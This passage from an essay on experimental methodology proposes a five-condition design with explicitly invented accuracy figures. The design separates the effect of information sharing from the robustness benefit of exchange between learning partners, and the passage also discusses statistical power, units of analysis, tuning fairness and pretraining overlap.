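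Researchers must decide how unfamiliar the new partner should be. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that partners from other runs of the same method are too easy a test, and adds 40 partners trained by four other methods. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate case, partners from different implementations of the same method, which varied in details such as network design and learning-rate schedule. Players averaged 4.89 points with partners from reruns of their own implementation and 4.85 with partners from other implementations, so in this case reruns were a fair substitute for different implementations. However, the researchers had discarded half of their 22 implementations for playing badly with familiar partners, and they tried only one method in one game.

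Learners can get better at playing with new partners without training with many partners. In *OvercookedV2*, starting practice games from a wider range of situations almost closed the gap between play with familiar partners and play with new ones in one kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that training on many different tasks with the same partner also improved play with new ones. A study that attributes this kind of robustness to exchange within a group should therefore give the comparison learners equally varied experience.

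### One design that combines the controls

A single experiment with five conditions can include the main controls. The accuracies below are invented. The ordinary accuracies are the summer figures from the museum example, and each is the average for learners tested alone.

| Condition | Training photographs | Ordinary accuracy | Winter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One half | 80% | 70% |
| Solo with pooled data | Both halves | 87% | 76% |
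| Exchange on the same data | The same half for both partners | 82% | 71.5% |
| Exchange on different data | A different half for each partner | 86% | 77% |
| Scrambled exchange | The same half for both partners | 81% | 70.5% |

The scrambled condition uses identical halves because scrambled messages can still reveal how often a partner gives each answer, as the experiments with number lists showed. If both partners have the same photographs, those frequencies can't convey anything about photographs the learner has not seen.

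Every condition also gets the same amount of computation. A solo learner can use its double share for more training, a larger network, or two separate networks and a final network that imitates their average output. The researcher chooses among these options by their scores on ordinary photographs set aside for that purpose. Differences in winter accuracy are then fairly easy to interpret.

| Comparison | Difference, points | What it estimates |
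|---|---|---|
| Pooled data − solo | 6 | The value of 5,000 more photographs to one learner |
| Scrambled exchange − solo | 0.5 | The effect of receiving messages unrelated to the photographs |
| Same-data exchange − scrambled exchange | 1 | The effect of message content drawn from the same photographs |
| Same-data exchange − solo | 1.5 | The whole effect of exchange without new data |
| Different-data exchange − same-data exchange | 5.5 | What the partner's different photographs add |
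| Different-data exchange − pooled data | 1 | The pair's lead over a learner with all the photographs |

The pair with different data scored seven points higher than the solo learner. Of those points, 5.5 required new photographs and 1.5 did not, so information sharing is the larger cause. The pair also scored one point higher than the learner with all the photographs, so both causes contributed.

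It is tempting to add the six points from pooled data to the 1.5 from same-data exchange and expect 7.5. The pair gained only seven, but this doesn't show that the two causes interfere with each other. The solo learner misclassifies 30% of winter photographs. Extra data removes a fifth of those errors, and exchange on the same data removes a twentieth. If each removes the same fraction of whatever errors remain, the two together leave

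$$30\%\times0.80\times0.95=22.8\%$$

which is an accuracy of 77.2%. So most of the missing half point would appear even if the causes worked independently, simply because an error can't be corrected twice.

The causes can also have real effects on each other. If more photographs and a disagreement penalty both weaken the water rule, each helps less when the other is present. But exchange can become more useful when the data differ, because two classifiers trained on different places may disagree about water where classifiers trained on the same place would not. The combined gain can then exceed the sum of the separate gains. There is no single correct way to divide such a joint effect, so a study should report the differences themselves instead of one percentage for each cause.

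A sixth condition, in which both partners train on all 10,000 photographs, would measure the benefit of exchange alone. In the different-data pair, each learner gets information about half of the collection only through its partner's messages, which lose some of the detail. The one-point lead over the pooled-data learner is therefore the benefit of exchange minus that loss.

Effective robustness measures how far a learner's winter accuracy is above or below the line through the two solo conditions, which the raw differences don't show. That line predicts a winter accuracy of 71.6% for the same-data pair, 75.1% for the different-data pair and 70.8% for the scrambled pair. (A real study would fit the line to many solo learners trained on random samples of different sizes.) The same-data pair is almost on the line, so exchange improved its bias but gave it no special protection in winter. The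 different-data pair is 1.9 points above the line, even though it is slightly worse than the pooled-data learner on ordinary photographs. If that result held up, it would suggest that having to agree with a partner that had different photographs discouraged rules that work only in summer.

### Runs, groups and tuning

A one-point lead means little without an estimate of how much scores vary when the experiment is repeated. To get that estimate, the researcher needs several complete runs of each condition, each with new random choices, such as the starting weights and the split of the collection. Using the same series of splits and starting weights for every condition makes the comparison more precise. Testing on more photographs gives a more exact score for one trained pair, but doesn't show how another pair with different starting weights or a different split would score.

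Within a run, the group is the unit of analysis. Partners influence each other, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a study trains ten pairs, individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, and partners' scores have a correlation of 0.8. Treating the 20 classifiers as independent gives a standard error of 0.22 points for the average. The correct figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.8}{2\times10}}=0.30$$

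The same applies to students who discuss a question in groups. If a teacher assigns whole classes to discussion or to solitary work, the class is the unit of analysis, because its students also share a teacher and a room.

Tests with new partners also need enough independent runs. Eight players from separate runs can form 28 mixed pairs, but only four pairs with no player in common. The usual practice of pairing everyone with everyone violates the assumption of independence, so Wolski and colleagues let each run contribute one pairing within an implementation when they estimate uncertainty. They also found that scores clustered around several distinct values, so a few runs could easily miss one of them. In one implementation, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker players.

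Prastalo and Jablonka's churn measurements have the same problem. They trained each method ten times and compared all 45 pairs of results. They then calculated confidence intervals by resampling those 45 comparisons, which come from only ten trained models (or jointly trained pairs), so the intervals are probably too narrow. The significance tests in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* pair results by test image and training run. They can show that one set of networks outlines these images better than another, but the study used only two pairs of collections, so the tests can't show that other hospitals would get the same benefit.

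The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If scores have a standard deviation of s between runs, a study needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5% significance level. With s equal to one point, that means about 7 runs for the 1.5-point effect of same-data exchange, 16 for the one-point lead over pooled data and 64 for the half point from scrambled messages. Checking whether the effects add up takes more still, because the calculation combines the errors of four averages. Detecting a half-point departure from a simple sum would take about 128 runs per condition. Few studies of large networks could afford that, so most will have to leave the question open.

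Unequal tuning can produce a false effect that more runs will not remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods designed to handle distribution shift on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarizes that work as showing that earlier reported gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Studies should therefore try the same number of settings for each condition and tune regularization separately for each, since codistilled networks needed less weight decay than networks trained alone.

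Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. The choice must not depend on the winter test, or the test stops measuring performance in unfamiliar conditions. Prastalo and Jablonka set a useful example by deciding in advance to use the strongest penalty that kept accuracy on one dataset within two points of ordinary training, then applying that penalty unchanged to eight others. A fixed rule prevents selective reporting, though it doesn't guarantee that the setting suits every dataset.

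### What the design cannot settle

The five conditions assume that the researcher knows what each learner has seen, which is rarely true of a model pretrained on web data. Starting both partners from one pretrained model ensures that neither brings in knowledge the other lacks, but the winter test may still not be a shift for either of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined a training set from which earlier researchers had removed images that closely resembled those in several standard tests. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings and similar pictures, so a model trained on it had already seen many pictures in the style that was meant to be unfamiliar.

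If every condition starts from the same pretrained model, such overlap can hide a difference between them by leaving the learners with few winter errors to correct, though it doesn't by itself create one. It also changes what the result means, because a partner may only be helping the learner use what it learned in pretraining. Training from scratch avoids the problem, but the results may not carry over to large pretrained models.

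Another, more basic objection is that any useful message is information, so if a partner's predictions help the learner, the robustness explanation would be information sharing under another name.

For partners with the same data, the objection has a fairly precise answer. Let D be their shared training data, T the true rule and M the partner's messages. The partner computes M from D and some random numbers that have nothing to do with T. In the notation of information theory,

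$$I(M;T\mid D)=0$$

which means that someone who already had D, and could compute without limit, would learn nothing more about T from the messages. The partner supplies no new evidence about birds. It can supply the result of a search that the learner did not carry out, or a reason to prefer one rule over another that fits equally well. Real learners have limited computation, so this can be valuable, and it is also why the solo learner must have as much computation as the pair.

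The answer assumes that the partner learned everything it knows from the data. If an engineer gives the partner a different design, that design may build in something true about images, which the equation doesn't cover. Whether passing on a good design choice counts as information or as a better bias is partly a matter of definition. The assumption is harder to meet with people, because no two students have the same past. With reinforcement learners, a message that contains no new evidence can still lead the learner to new evidence by changing what it does next.
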